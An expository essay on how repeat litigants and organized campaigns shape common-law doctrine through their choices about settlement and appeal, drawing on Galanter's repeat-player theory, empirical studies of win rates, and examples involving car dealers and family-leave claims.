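# How Frequent Litigants and Organized Campaigns Reshape Legal Doctrine

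## How court decisions become rules, and why frequent litigants care

In the United States and other countries with a common-law tradition, courts make part of the law by deciding disputes. When a judge decides a legal question that no statute clearly answers, the decision becomes a precedent, which later courts must follow, or choose to follow, in similar cases. The judge does not choose the question, which reaches the court because one party sued, another resisted, and they did not settle. Anyone who influences which disputes reach a decision, which judge hears them, and which arguments are made can influence the resulting rule, which then applies to people who had no part in the case.

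Lawyers use the terms strategic litigation and impact litigation for bringing, defending or settling cases in order to change the law beyond the case at hand. Civil-rights organizations are the best-known practitioners. Insurers, manufacturers and government departments can do it too, sometimes without filing a suit, because a defendant who chooses which claims to settle and which to fight also chooses what courts will rule on.

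### From trial to precedent

A federal lawsuit usually begins in one of the 94 district courts, the federal trial courts, where a judge or jury finds the facts and the judge applies the law. According to *Appeals*, a public guide from U.S. Courts, the loser can normally appeal to a court of appeals, whose judges concentrate on whether the trial court applied the law correctly and do so without a jury, witnesses or new evidence. State court systems, which handle most American lawsuits, are organized similarly.

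Appeals produce most of the binding rules. Twelve of the 13 federal courts of appeals each cover a region called a circuit. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026), a published appeals decision binds every federal trial court in its circuit. It also generally binds later panels of the same appeals court until the full court, the Supreme Court or Congress changes the rule. Courts in other circuits can disagree, sometimes for years.

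The Supreme Court could end every such disagreement, but it chooses its own cases, by granting petitions for certiorari (requests for review), and it takes few. In its 2024 term, parties filed 3,856 cases and the Court decided 68 argued cases. The Congressional Research Service counted 3,420 precedential opinions from the 12 regional appeals courts in fiscal 2025. According to U.S. Courts, 85.9 percent of the appeals those courts decided on the merits that year ended in an unpublished decision, which resolves the appeal without binding later panels. Roughly one in seven of those appeals produced a binding rule, and most of those rules will never come before the Supreme Court. For a company that expects to face the same legal question hundreds of times, one published opinion can matter more than the judgment in that case.

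### Why most disputes leave no rule

Few lawsuits get close to that point. In 1990, 4.3 percent of the civil cases that federal district courts closed had reached trial. By 2025 the share was 0.4 percent, or 1,681 of 407,379 cases, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. But in *The Visible Trial*, a study of federal filings from 1980 to 2019, Tracey George and Albert Yoon found that judges also decide disputes through pretrial rulings, or shape them by signaling what they think of each side's case.

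Many of the rest settle, meaning that the parties agree on terms and end the case themselves. Lawyers often put the settlement rate at 95 percent, but that figure counts every case that didn't go to trial as a settlement. *Settlement as Construct* (Alexander, Dahlberg and Tucker, 2024) instead used language models to classify the court records of about 347,000 closed civil cases filed in 2016 and 2017. It found that the parties had resolved about 57 percent of them in full or in part.

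Parties settle mostly because settlement costs less than trial, comes sooner and removes the risk of a bad verdict. Court rules also encourage it. Judges hold pretrial conferences partly for that purpose, and Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence stops a party from using its opponent's settlement offer as an admission of fault.

A settlement normally sets no precedent because it is a private bargain. The defendant pays, or promises to change something, and the plaintiff drops the claim. No court has answered the disputed question of law, so later courts have no ruling to follow. If the parties settle while an appeal is pending, the appeals court usually doesn't issue the opinion that would have bound courts in its circuit.

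### One-shotters and repeat players

In *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), the law professor Marc Galanter asked what follows from this arrangement when some parties come to court constantly and others come once. He started with the people involved, whereas most analysts had started with the rules and traced their effects on people. He wanted to know when litigation could shift advantages toward those who had few, and he warned that his answers were conjectures. The essay nonetheless became a founding text. *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (Grossman, Macaulay and Kritzer 1999), which introduced papers from a conference on the essay, reported that it had more than 630 citations in a single index.

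A one-shotter rarely goes to court. Galanter's examples are the spouse in a divorce, the person seeking compensation for a car accident and the defendant in a criminal case. A repeat player, such as an insurer, a prosecutor or a finance company, handles many similar cases over time. Galanter meant these as two ends of a continuum. Many people fall in between, such as the professional criminal, who knows the courts well, and the taxpayer, who will get another tax bill next year.

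In its purest form, a repeat player has had many similar disputes and expects more, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shotter's claim may be too large relative to the person's means, as with a serious injury, or too small to justify the cost of enforcing it, as when a store gives a shopper less than the weight paid for.

How much each side cares about the legal rule depends on whether the parties are repeat players or one-shotters. Galanter thought that in the great majority of cases a repeat player pursues a one-shotter, as when a lender sues a debtor or a prosecutor charges a defendant. Only the repeat player in such a case has much interest in the state of the law. Two parents fighting over custody may both be indifferent to it, so he expected such disputes to produce few appeals and few test cases, which are lawsuits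 chosen or arranged to obtain a rule. Two repeat players who need each other's business tend to settle disputes privately. When they do go to court, he expected them to spend heavily on legal argument and appeal often, because the resulting rule will affect both of them in the future.

### What repetition buys

The first advantage on Galanter's list is advance intelligence. A repeat player has been through similar disputes before and can arrange the next transaction with a lawsuit in mind. For example, a landlord writes the lease and collects a deposit, so if the tenancy ends badly, the landlord already has the money and the tenant has to recover it.

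Frequent litigants also have an advantage in expertise. An insurer has specialists ready and spreads their cost over thousands of claims, so each new case costs little to start. Experienced claims adjusters can do much of the negotiating without a lawyer. The accident victim has to find a lawyer and learn how the process works for a single claim.

Repeat players also get to know the officials. Galanter quotes a study by Herbert Jacob of creditors collecting debts from people's wages. The court clerk scheduled cases so that frequent users did not have to come in every day, and got to know them over some months. Jacob saw no other favoritism, but thought the clerk listened more readily to the creditor's story than to the debtor's because the creditor was familiar.

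A company that is often in court has a bargaining reputation to protect. If it gives in easily today, future opponents will demand more, so its threat to fight is believable. A one-shotter has no such reputation to protect, so it finds it harder to convince anyone that an offer is final.

Frequent litigants can also bear risk more easily. Suppose that a claimant has an even chance of winning $200,000 or nothing. The claim is worth $100,000 on average, but someone with hospital bills may well take $60,000 rather than risk getting nothing. An insurer with a thousand such claims can hold out because it will pay close to the average per claim, however any one of them turns out. Studies of car-accident claims that Galanter cites found that small claims were overpaid and large ones underpaid. He read the shortfall on large claims as the discount that claimants accept to avoid delay and risk.

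The remaining advantages he describes before his main prediction concern the rules themselves. A repeat player can lobby for rules that favor it, and its experience makes it persuasive to legislators. Because repeat players are relatively few, they can act together more easily. They can also try to win favorable rules in court.

### The tangible part and the rule part

Galanter divided the outcome of a case into two parts. The tangible part is the money, the property or the prison sentence. The rule part is whatever in the decision will influence later cases. He used no symbols, but the idea can be written as a formula. If a party expects *n* similar disputes, and a ruling would change its average result in each by *d* dollars, then its rule stake, the amount it stands to gain or lose in future cases, is *n* × *d*.

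Parents fighting over their only child will have no similar disputes later, so only the tangible result matters to them. A carmaker may face many similar disputes, which can justify spending more on one case. In an example Galanter takes from Stewart Macaulay's study of carmakers and their dealers, a manufacturer can afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers' time for a case it could have settled for $10,000. If it wins a rule that saves it $300 in each of a hundred later disputes, it recovers the extra $30,000.

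Repeat players and one-shotters differ in how much they care about precedent, and this affects which cases settle. A repeat player that fears a bad ruling can offer more than the individual claim is worth, because settling also avoids a precedent. A one-shotter who attaches no value to the precedent has little reason to refuse. When the facts favor the repeat player, it can keep its offer low and let the court decide, or appeal if it loses. Over many disputes, this removes cases that would have produced rules against the repeat player and leaves those likely to produce rules in its favor. Galanter therefore expected precedents to be "relatively skewed toward those favorable to RP" (repeat player).

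Galanter had one suggestive figure, which he took from Robert Scigliano. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, approved appeals there in about a tenth of the cases the government had lost and could appeal, while the government's opponents appealed nearly half of theirs. This shows that the government was selective, but not necessarily that it chose appeals for the precedents they might set. Scigliano explained the selectiveness partly by how little most single defeats mattered to the government.

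The prediction rests on two assumptions that do not always hold. One is that settlements do not affect later cases. Galanter noted that car-accident lawyers share information about past settlements, which gives those settlements "a kind of precedent value". The other is that one-shotters do not care about rules. He cites a survey that asked Detroit residents how they had wanted their most serious problem settled. Justice or vindication of their legal rights was the aim of 31 percent of those reporting discrimination, compared with 4 percent of those with problems over expensive purchases and none of those with landlord-tenant problems. A plaintiff who wants a court to declare that she was wronged is harder to persuade to settle, and so is a prisoner challenging a conviction, who has unlimited time and nothing further to lose.

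### How far the theory reaches

Galanter argued that courts wait for parties to bring them cases, and that repeat players have better opportunities to bring promising cases forward and hold unpromising ones back. But he also wrote that legal tradition, outside ideas and judges' own preferences shape rules, and that the law could still shift in favor of one-shotters overall.

Most disputes have nothing to do with what the rules are or should be. Two drivers may disagree about the color of a traffic light, for example, without disagreeing about what a red light means. Settlement policy in such cases concerns money, and the people who carry it out have their own interests. Galanter cites evidence that insurers sometimes took large claims to court when settling would have been better for the company, because the settlement would have endangered the career of whoever approved it.

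A high court's rule may also fail to affect people's everyday dealings, which Galanter called a failure of "penetration". He cites a study of the Detroit landlord-tenant court after tenants had gained new legal defenses. Tenants raised those defenses in 3 percent of cases, and landlords got everything they asked for in 97 percent. Repeat players can better judge which rules will affect everyday dealings, and can better afford to enforce the ones they like. Counting favorable precedents can therefore overstate what one-shotters have won.

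Repeat players are not always rich. Galanter's counterexample is the homeless alcoholic, whom the police arrest repeatedly and who has no resources to bargain with or to plan ahead. A wealthy person on trial for the first time, by contrast, is a one-shotter. In a sequel, *Afterword* (1975), Galanter compared the two types to a shark and a sailor who has fallen overboard, since both can swim but only the shark does it for a living. Organizations won more often than individuals in the court figures he had gathered, but he conceded in the sequel that he had no direct evidence that the advantages on his list were the reason.

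### What one-shotters can do about it

A one-shotter occasionally has an advantage because they do not have to deal with the same opponent again and can fight without fear of reprisal. Galanter observed that even a reputation for being unreasonable may help a one-shotter who can do real damage and make the threat believable.

Individuals can close some of the gap by hiring a specialist. A lawyer who represents injured people all year has expertise and contacts that each client lacks. Grossman and colleagues list contingent fees, which pay the lawyer out of the winnings, as one device that gives individuals some of a repeat player's advantages. But the lawyer cannot treat a series of clients as one long-run player. Professional ethics forbid steering a client away from a good claim because losing it might hurt the next client, though a company may drop any of its own cases to protect its later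 ones.

Galanter thought organizing litigants was more promising than just winning better rules, because favorable rules were already fairly plentiful but few parties could pursue a long-term strategy. Tenants can form a union, and composers can assign their small individual claims to a society such as ASCAP, which collects fees for performances of their music. A class action, which combines many people's claims in one suit, can raise the stakes so high that the defendant can no longer risk losing that case for the sake of better results over many cases.

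A test case, he wrote, is "an unthinkable undertaking" for a pure one-shotter, and it usually takes an organization to bring one. His example is the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People's (NAACP) lawsuits against restrictive covenants, private agreements that barred Black families from buying or occupying homes. The NAACP chose clients to advance an interest instead of serving whoever came to it. That made it a repeat player, and the neighborhood associations opposing it in these lawsuits were the ones at a disadvantage.

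## Do frequent litigants win more often?

Galanter had only scattered evidence that repeat players win more often. Researchers have since counted the winners in tens of thousands of cases. Governments win far more often than their opponents, and businesses beat individuals by a smaller and less consistent margin. These counts have not established whether these parties win because they are in court so often.

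### Counting wins on appeal

Most of the studies use appeals, because written opinions record who the parties were and who won. A raw count of wins would be misleading, because appeals courts uphold most of the decisions they review. A party that usually wins at trial will mostly be defending those wins on appeal, and will look successful for that reason alone. Researchers therefore use a measure called net advantage, which is the share of its own appeals that a party wins minus the share its opponents win when they appeal. If the type of party made no difference, every type would score about zero.

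Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987), sampled 5,904 cases from 16 state supreme courts, taking every fifth year from 1870 to 1970. They saw reasons to expect either side to do better. Galanter's arguments suggested that the stronger party would win more often. But many state judges had to win elections and might favor the weaker party, and a company with its own legal department might file appeals with little merit just to delay payment. The stronger party did do better, but only slightly. Songer, Sheehan and Haire, in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999), put the average advantage at about 5 percentage points.

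Songer and his co-authors found much larger gaps in the federal courts of appeals. They used a random sample of published decisions from every circuit between 1925 and 1988. The courts upheld 72 percent of the decisions in the sample.

| Party | Success in its own appeals | Opponents' success in appeals against it | Net advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 26.1% | 38.7% | −12.6 |
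| Businesses | 30.8% | 33.6% | −2.8 |
| State and local governments | 45.0% | 29.4% | +15.6 |
| Federal government | 51.3% | 25.7% | +25.6 |

These averages mix different opponents, so the study also compared particular pairings. Businesses had a net advantage of 6.3 points over individuals, while the federal government had an advantage of 34.5 points over individuals and 21.9 over businesses. Criminal appeals account for part of the government's lead, because convicted defendants often appeal even with weak cases. The federal government's advantage over individuals was 26.7 points in civil cases, compared with 43.2 in criminal cases.

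The government's lead persisted through all five periods the researchers compared, and the overall pattern remained when they adjusted for the judges' political party. Businesses' lead over individuals was much less stable. It reached 33.6 points between 1937 and 1945, but in the 1960s individuals led by 6.4 points.

Courts in other countries show a similar ranking, with exceptions. Songer and colleagues cite a study of the English Court of Appeal in which governments had a 25-point advantage over companies, and companies a 14-point advantage over individuals. In the Philippine Supreme Court, however, individuals did better than both governments and businesses. Stacia Haynie, who studied that court, suggested that courts in developing societies may support redistribution to strengthen their own legitimacy. *Ideology, Status, and the Differential Success of Direct Parties* (Sheehan, Mishler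 and Songer, 1992) found no consistent advantage for better-resourced parties at the U.S. Supreme Court.

The broadest comparison is *Does Privilege Prevail?* (2024), which covers more than 15,000 outcomes in the high courts of six countries. Haynie, Randazzo and Sheehan, who wrote it, told University of Virginia Press' *Authors' Corner* that national governments had a substantial advantage and that individuals were often at a significant disadvantage. Businesses that spent more were significantly more likely to win. The results also varied with the area of law and with each country's politics and economy, so figures from one court don't reliably apply to another.

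### How much of the effect is the government?

The federal government wins so often that it could account for much of the American pattern by itself. In *Reexamining Litigant Success in State Supreme Courts* (1999), Farole found that governments, and not necessarily all repeat players, came out ahead in the five courts he studied. To find out why, Szmer, Songer and Bowie analyzed federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 and interviewed more than 60 appeals judges for *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2016).

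Almost none of the judges knew the academic research, but many gave explanations similar to Galanter's. They thought government lawyers were good on average and the government appealed only its stronger cases. One judge said the government would appeal a Social Security award only if it thought the award was outrageous. Another thought this screening probably mattered more than the quality of argument, because public defenders often argued well too.

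The researchers measured the quality of each side's lawyers by combining the number of earlier federal appeals the arguing lawyer had handled, whether that lawyer had attended an elite law school, and the number of lawyers on the team. The median lawyer arguing for the federal government had handled 19 earlier appeals, compared with 5 for lawyers representing large corporations. More powerful parties generally had better lawyers by this measure.

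Appellants with better lawyers also tended to do better. The researchers compared appellants whose lawyers outclassed the other side's by more than usual with appellants whose lawyers fell short by a similar margin. A judge was 8 percentage points more likely to vote for an appellant in the first group. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for the type of party. Some of the apparent effect of better lawyers therefore reflects the clients they represent, and the type of party still mattered when the lawyers were equally good.

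When Szmer and colleagues removed every case involving the federal government, good lawyers still helped. More powerful parties still did better when defending a decision on appeal, but they had no measurable advantage when they appealed. The federal government did best in the appeals it brought. Even after adjusting for the lawyers, a judge was about 36 percentage points more likely to vote for the government when it appealed than for an appellant in a case without the government.

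The researchers concluded that choosing winnable appeals helps the federal government, and they found no evidence that it helps other powerful parties. But their test does not rule out an advantage from settling. Outside the government's cases, the remaining advantage was the defender's, and a company that settles with an opponent who has a strong appeal keeps a likely defeat off its record as a defender.

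### Rulings on expert evidence

Appeals are a small part of litigation, and many cases depend on rulings that trial judges make much earlier, such as whether an expert may testify. Since the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, federal trial judges have had to decide whether an expert's evidence is reliable enough to use. Medical malpractice cases require expert evidence, so a party whose expert is excluded can lose the case.

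O'Brien and colleagues (2026) studied a random sample of 811 federal rulings from 2015 to 2018 on motions to exclude experts. They ranked the parties on an eight-level scale, with individuals at the bottom, private and then public companies in the middle, and the federal government at the top. They subtracted the rank of the party defending the expert from the rank of the party seeking exclusion. Half of the parties seeking exclusion outranked their opponents, and about a third ranked below them.

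The estimated chance of full exclusion of the expert's testimony was 35 percent when the party seeking it had the greatest possible advantage in rank, and 13 percent when that party had the greatest possible disadvantage. The estimated chance that the judge would deny the motion outright was 40 percent in the first situation and 65 percent in the second. These estimates are adjusted for the area of law, the circuit, the judge and the side that hired the expert. They compare the two ends of the scale, such as the federal government against an individual and the reverse, so the typical difference is smaller.

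The study's descriptive figures conflict with its adjusted estimates. The descriptive figures show 52 percent of motions granted in full and 24 percent denied, but denial is the most likely result throughout the adjusted estimates. For parties of equal rank, those estimates work out to about 53 percent denied and 22 percent granted. The "granted" and "denied" labels on the descriptive figures appear to be swapped. A smaller sample from the same database and years fits this explanation, since judges admitted 55 percent of the contested evidence in full and excluded 23 percent. The adjusted estimates are therefore the better ones to use.

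The effect of rank also varied with the judge's ideology, which the researchers estimated from the politics of the president and senators involved in the appointment. Each additional step of advantage in rank made a denial about 7 points less likely before the most conservative judges but about 6 points more likely before the most liberal judges, where the lower-ranked party did better. The effect reversed in this way for denial and partial exclusion. For full exclusion, it was close to zero before most judges and did not clearly reverse.

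Judges may be treating the parties differently, or the parties may be choosing different cases to pursue. A company might settle after drawing a liberal judge and fight on after drawing a conservative one. O'Brien and colleagues raise this possibility but could not test it because they had only the rulings. In *The Role of Ideology in Judicial Evaluations of Experts*, Helland (2019) compared rulings on the same plaintiffs' experts across several lawsuits and still found that judges' ideology had an important effect. That makes differences between the experts an unlikely explanation, but it does not show which cases the parties had already settled.

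### Why the missing settlements matter

Every study that counts decisions leaves out the disputes that settled. This distorts the results because decided cases are not a random sample of disputes, a problem called a selection effect. George Priest and Benjamin Klein gave the classic account of it in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984).

In their model, each side estimates the plaintiff's chance of winning, and the two go to trial only if they disagree by enough to outweigh the cost. Suppose that a claim is worth $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $20,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70 percent chance of winning expects $70,000 less costs, and will accept any offer above $50,000. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 50 percent expects to lose $50,000 plus costs, and will pay up to $70,000. They settle somewhere in between. If *p* is the plaintiff's estimate, *d* the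 defendant's, *J* the amount at stake and *C* the combined cost of a trial beyond the cost of settling, they go to trial only when

(*p* − *d*) × *J* > *C*.

In this example, the plaintiff's estimate would have to exceed the defendant's by more than 40 percentage points.

Both sides can usually recognize a very strong or very weak claim, so those claims settle. The claims that go to trial are mostly close, and each side wins about half of them. If the law became harsher toward plaintiffs, different claims would become the close ones, but plaintiffs might still win about half of the trials. Priest and Klein expected this result when the parties' estimates are accurate and both have the same amount at stake. When the estimates are rougher, a change in the law still affects the win rate, but less strongly.

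The prediction changes if one side has more to lose. Suppose the defendant is a repeat player, and losing would also cost it $200,000 in later cases. A 20 percent chance of losing would now cost it $60,000 on average, plus $20,000 for the trial, so it would pay up to $80,000 to settle. Even a plaintiff who was certain to win would accept that, so the case can reach trial only if the defendant thinks its chance of losing is below 20 percent. If its estimates are sound, it will win more than 80 percent of its trials, even if most of the original claims against it were good.

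A high win rate can therefore mean that a party is strong in court or that it settles its weak cases. The model fits appeals less well, because a convicted defendant usually has little to lose by appealing, and someone who has lost a large sum may sensibly pay for an appeal with a one-in-four chance of success. But a party with a precedent to protect can still settle before the appeals court rules.

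Win rates also give every decision the same weight. Songer and his co-authors recorded a reversal as a win for the appellant whether the opinion set a broad or narrow rule. In *A Classic at 25* (1999), a commentary on Galanter's essay and the research it inspired, Lempert pointed out that powerful parties could win most appeals but set few important precedents, while their opponents' fewer wins changed the law. To find out who shapes the rules, researchers have to examine the content of decisions and the disputes that never led to one, which is the subject of models of legal change.

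### Is it repetition, or money and power?

Lempert mainly objected that nobody had shown that repeat play itself matters. Repeat players in these studies are usually also rich or powerful, and governments have public standing as well. Any of these advantages could explain their success.

Galanter recognized that frequent court appearances do not help everyone. Criminal defendants with earlier convictions receive harsher sentences, and they do worse before juries because prosecutors can use those convictions to discredit their testimony. Lempert argued that experience helps, at most, parties that already have power. A proper test would compare equally powerful parties that differ in how often they go to court. Lempert found only one study in his symposium that came close, on Russian companies. It found no consistent effect, but it examined how the companies managed disputes, not how often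 they won in court.

The large American studies could not compare frequent litigants with infrequent ones because they sorted parties by type and did not count their lawsuits. Songer and colleagues partly checked whether type was a good guide to experience. In a sample of 30 cases, none of the individuals had appeared in the federal courts of appeals in the previous five years. In a sample of 50 cases involving businesses, 24 of the businesses had. "Individual" was therefore a good stand-in for "one-shotter", but many of the businesses also lacked recent experience in these courts. Lempert added that even a frequent litigant may have no experience of the kind of case it is fighting.

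In the same symposium, Epp (1999) defended these stand-ins in *The Two Motifs of "Why the 'Haves' Come Out Ahead"* as reasonable because few individuals meet Galanter's definition of a repeat player. He conceded that researchers lacked better data on the parties' resources and goals. Some litigants sue for delay or publicity, and get what they want even when they lose. Epp's defense supports the conclusion that organizations do better than individuals, but it doesn't separate the effects of experience and money.

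Songer and his co-authors had a more direct argument for experience. In their data, the appellant's status affected the result more than the status of the party defending the decision. Each step up from individual to business to state government to federal government raised an appellant's odds of winning by 39 percent, while a similar step for the defending party lowered the appellant's odds by only 10 percent. Money should help both sides, they reasoned, but only the party that lost below can choose whether to appeal, so they thought the difference might reflect repeat players' skill in choosing which cases to appeal.

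Lempert's simpler explanation was that government lawyers are more selective about what they appeal. Private lawyers usually get paid whether or not an appeal succeeds, so they have little reason to discourage one. Government lawyers earn nothing extra from an appeal, and a string of defeats may hurt their careers. They also have more cases than they can appeal, so they drop the weak ones. This selection would raise the government's success rate without any plan to shape precedent. Szmer and colleagues later found that powerful appellants had no measurable advantage once the federal government's cases were removed, which fits Lempert's explanation better than Songer's.

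Khan (2015), in *'To Have and Have Not'*, recorded the wealth and occupation of people in early civil district courts and how many lawsuits each had filed. The frequent litigants were richer, but wealth did not affect who won. Results depended more on the type of case, and Khan concluded that the courts mainly served as an effective way to enforce debts.

Debt cases also show why a win rate means little unless we know how many of the claims were valid. Lempert observed that a lender that wins 90 percent of its cases has done badly if 95 percent of its claims were good. The lender may also collect only part of what the court awards. Lempert cites a study by Neil Vidmar of small claims courts, where businesses won most of their cases against individuals. When Vidmar counted a win only if the business got at least half the amount it had asked for, the advantage disappeared.

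## Choosing which cases to fight and which to settle

A company facing a claim can pay to end it or let a court decide. For a repeat player, the choice depends on both the money at issue now and the rule stake, which is what the ruling would cost or save it in later cases. The company has to estimate its chance of losing and the size of the rule stake, then compare the expected cost of going to court with what the claimant would accept.

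Suppose a company expects 500 similar claims, and an unfavorable rule would add $2,000 to the cost of each, or $1 million in total. One claimant has a 60 percent chance of winning $50,000, and her case depends on the disputed legal question, so her victory would also establish the unfavorable rule. If she cares only about her own award, her claim is worth $30,000 to her. The company has a 60 percent chance of losing both the $50,000 award and the $1 million in added costs, so its expected loss is $630,000. These figures leave out legal costs and anything the company would gain from a favorable rule.

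Any payment between $30,000 and $630,000 suits both sides better than a trial, so they should settle easily and leave no precedent.

The company still has to protect its bargaining reputation, so it will try to keep the payment near $30,000. If a generous settlement adds $2,000 to the cost of each of the next 500 claims, the company will pay as much as the bad rule would have cost it. Governments may have a different reason not to settle a well-known case, which Grossman and colleagues identified as bad publicity.

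A favorable rule changes the calculation. Suppose that a win would save the company $2,000 on each later claim. Fighting the claimant with a 60 percent chance would now cost it $230,000 on average, which is still far more than she would accept. But if she had only a 20 percent chance, the company would gain $590,000 on average from a ruling, so it would have no reason to pay her anything. If both sides put the claimant's chance at *p*, a bad rule would cost the company *R*, a good rule would save it *G*, and the two sides' combined legal costs are *C*, the company does better in court when

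(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *R* + *C*.

The size of the award doesn't affect the cut-off, because whatever the company pays, the claimant receives. If a favorable precedent would gain the company $1 million, an unfavorable one would lose it $1 million, and the two sides' combined litigation costs are $100,000, the cut-off is a 45 percent chance that the claimant wins. A claims manager, or an AI system doing the same job, would settle claims with a higher chance than that and fight the rest.

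A company that fights a weak claim can get a favorable precedent only if the claimant keeps litigating. A claimant with a 20 percent chance of winning $50,000 has an expected recovery of $10,000, and may give up if pursuing the case would cost more than that.

### Deciding whether to appeal

A company faces the same choice after losing at trial. A federal trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges, so the company can pay the $50,000 and keep the question open for its other cases. If it appeals and loses again, a published opinion will bind the trial courts throughout the circuit. If the precedent would save or cost the company $1 million, depending on who wins, the company needs about a 49 percent chance of success to justify the appeal, even if the appeal costs nothing. A one-shotter who has lost $50,000 and can appeal for $10,000 needs only a 20 percent chance.

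The Solicitor General's selectiveness about Supreme Court appeals fits this pattern. But the other figures Galanter took from Scigliano's 1971 study suggest that this selectiveness did little to raise the government's success rate. The government won about 70 percent of the appeals it brought, compared with about two-thirds for appellants of all kinds.

Between 1964 and 1966, the government won 56 percent of the cases in which it was defending a decision, although parties in that position normally won only about a third. Its opponents had chosen these appeals, so the government's care in choosing its own cannot directly explain its success. Scigliano attributed the success to the government's agreement with the Court on doctrine, its expert lawyers, and the trust its restraint had earned from the justices. The Solicitor General helped the Court manage its workload by holding back a flood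 of appeals. If Scigliano was right, turning down weak appeals can help a frequent litigant even in cases it did not choose.

A frequent litigant can also coordinate several cases. Galanter quotes Rothstein, who observed that such a party can delay some cases and hurry others, or obtain conflicting rulings from lower courts to encourage a higher court to step in.

### Carmakers and their dealers

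In 1956, after many complaints from car dealers about manufacturers' power over them, Congress passed a law that let dealers sue manufacturers for failing to act in good faith in carrying out or ending a franchise. The industry warned that dealers would win cases they would previously have lost. *The Judicial Treatment of the Automobile Dealer Franchise Act* (Martin, 1963) found that the courts' decisions had not borne out that warning.

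In *Law and the Balance of Power*, Macaulay attributed part of the manufacturers' success to their control over which disputes reached a judge. They could settle when the facts favored the dealer, and defend or appeal when the facts were against the dealer. Most dealers wanted money more than a precedent, so they accepted settlements. Few of these cases exposed a manufacturer to a large payment, but any of them could affect how its field staff had to treat dealers.

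The manufacturers also improved with practice. A dealer's lawyer had usually never argued a case under the new law, and might be working for a share of the winnings, which limited the time the lawyer could spend on the case. The manufacturers' lawyers refined the same basic brief from case to case. They could even change how the company kept records to prepare for the next suit.

The main legal dispute was about what good faith meant. The law described it as a duty to act fairly "so as to guarantee" each side freedom from coercion and intimidation. Manufacturers argued that only coercion or intimidation broke this duty. Dealers replied that coercion was just one example of bad faith. They pointed out that the law also gave manufacturers a defense when a dealer acted in bad faith. That defense would be almost useless if only coercion counted, because few dealers could coerce a carmaker.

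Chaifetz (1967) reports in *Trade Regulation* that after ten years no court had accepted the dealers' reading. Chaifetz thought judges had adopted the manufacturers' view with too little reasoning, but they had evidence for it. In the House debate on the bill, the chairman of the Judiciary Committee had confirmed that coercion and intimidation limited the words "fair and equitable". Judges might have read the law the same way even if the dealers with the best facts had reached court first, so case selection explains the manufacturers' success only in part.

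The selection was also far from perfect. In *Kotula v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a jury found that a Ford representative had threatened to end a dealer's franchise unless he bought a particular truck. Ford fought the case rather than settling it, and won on appeal because the dealer had not proved that the threat caused the later termination.

In *Volkswagen Interamericana v. Rohlsen* (1966), a dealer said that company executives had demanded a one-third interest in a new franchise that would replace his own. The company lost before a jury, appealed, and lost again. The appeals court's ruling was the first appellate decision in a dealer's favor under the law, and it gave later dealers a useful distinction between demands that help only the manufacturer and demands that help both sides. If the company had paid the jury's award instead of appealing, the court could not have drawn that distinction.

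### Family-leave claims

A new statute gives employers a similar opportunity because courts have not yet interpreted it. The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 covers employers with at least 50 employees. Eligible workers can take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave for a new child, their own serious illness or the care of a seriously ill close relative. They can then return to the same job or an equivalent one.

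Albiston (1999), in *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process*, analyzed early judicial opinions on the Family and Medical Leave Act and argued that employers shaped its meaning by settling cases they were likely to lose and litigating those they were likely to win. Workers with strong claims received settlements, so the published opinions that judges used to interpret the Act came disproportionately from weaker claims. Albiston called this "the paradox of losing by winning". She also explained how early opinions might influence later ones, in which case an unrepresentative first group of cases could matter for years.

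Court procedure strengthens this effect. An employer can ask the judge to reject a claim before trial. If the judge agrees, the case ends with a ruling against the worker, which may become a precedent. If the judge refuses, the employer usually cannot appeal immediately but still has time to settle. Workers with strong claims are therefore less likely to get a final ruling on what the Act means. In her later book, *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, Albiston concluded that such procedures filter out the cases most likely to produce broad interpretations of workers' rights.

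Opinions alone cannot show how strong the settled claims were, but later figures show that employers did not settle every case they were going to lose. Webber's *Families Are More Popular Than Feminism* reports that workers suing under the Act were nearly twice as likely to win as those suing under discrimination laws, and that they won about 60 percent of trials.

Employers can also settle strong discrimination claims, so settlement alone does not easily explain why workers did better under one law than the other. Webber suggested that judges find leave laws less controversial because they resemble a general workplace benefit. The trial figures are still compatible with Albiston's argument about precedent, because a jury can award a worker money without setting a precedent on what the Act means, and the employer can pay the award instead of appealing.

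### A model of courts that learn from precedents

In these examples, a litigant gains by winning the right cases. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (Dutz, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to study how much a litigant can change the law just by choosing which cases a high court hears. Its real-world example of a carefully chosen lawsuit is *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school segregation case.

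In the model, each case is a point that represents its facts. The high court has a fixed rule for deciding every case. The lower courts do not know that rule, so they infer one from the high court's past decisions. A strategic litigator knows both the high court's rule and how the lower courts infer theirs. It chooses which cases to bring to the high court so that the lower courts will decide as many later cases as possible the way it wants.

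In the simplest version, a single number from 0 to 1 describes each case, with higher numbers meaning stronger facts for the plaintiff. A lower court copies the result of the nearest precedent. Suppose the high court has decided two cases, one at 0.2 for the defendant and one at 0.8 for the plaintiff, so the lower courts put the boundary halfway between them, at 0.5. The high court would rule for the plaintiff in every case above 0.4, but it has not had the chance to say so.

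A defendant who expects many such cases now settles the others and litigates only one, at 0.39. The high court rules for the defendant, as its own rule requires. The closest precedents on either side of the boundary are now 0.39 and 0.8, so the boundary moves to 0.595. Plaintiffs between 0.4 and 0.595 will lose in the lower courts, although the high court would have ruled for them. If cases are spread evenly along the line, the share that the lower courts decide differently than the high court would rises from 10 percent to 19.5 percent, even though the high court has decided every case before it correctly by its own standard.

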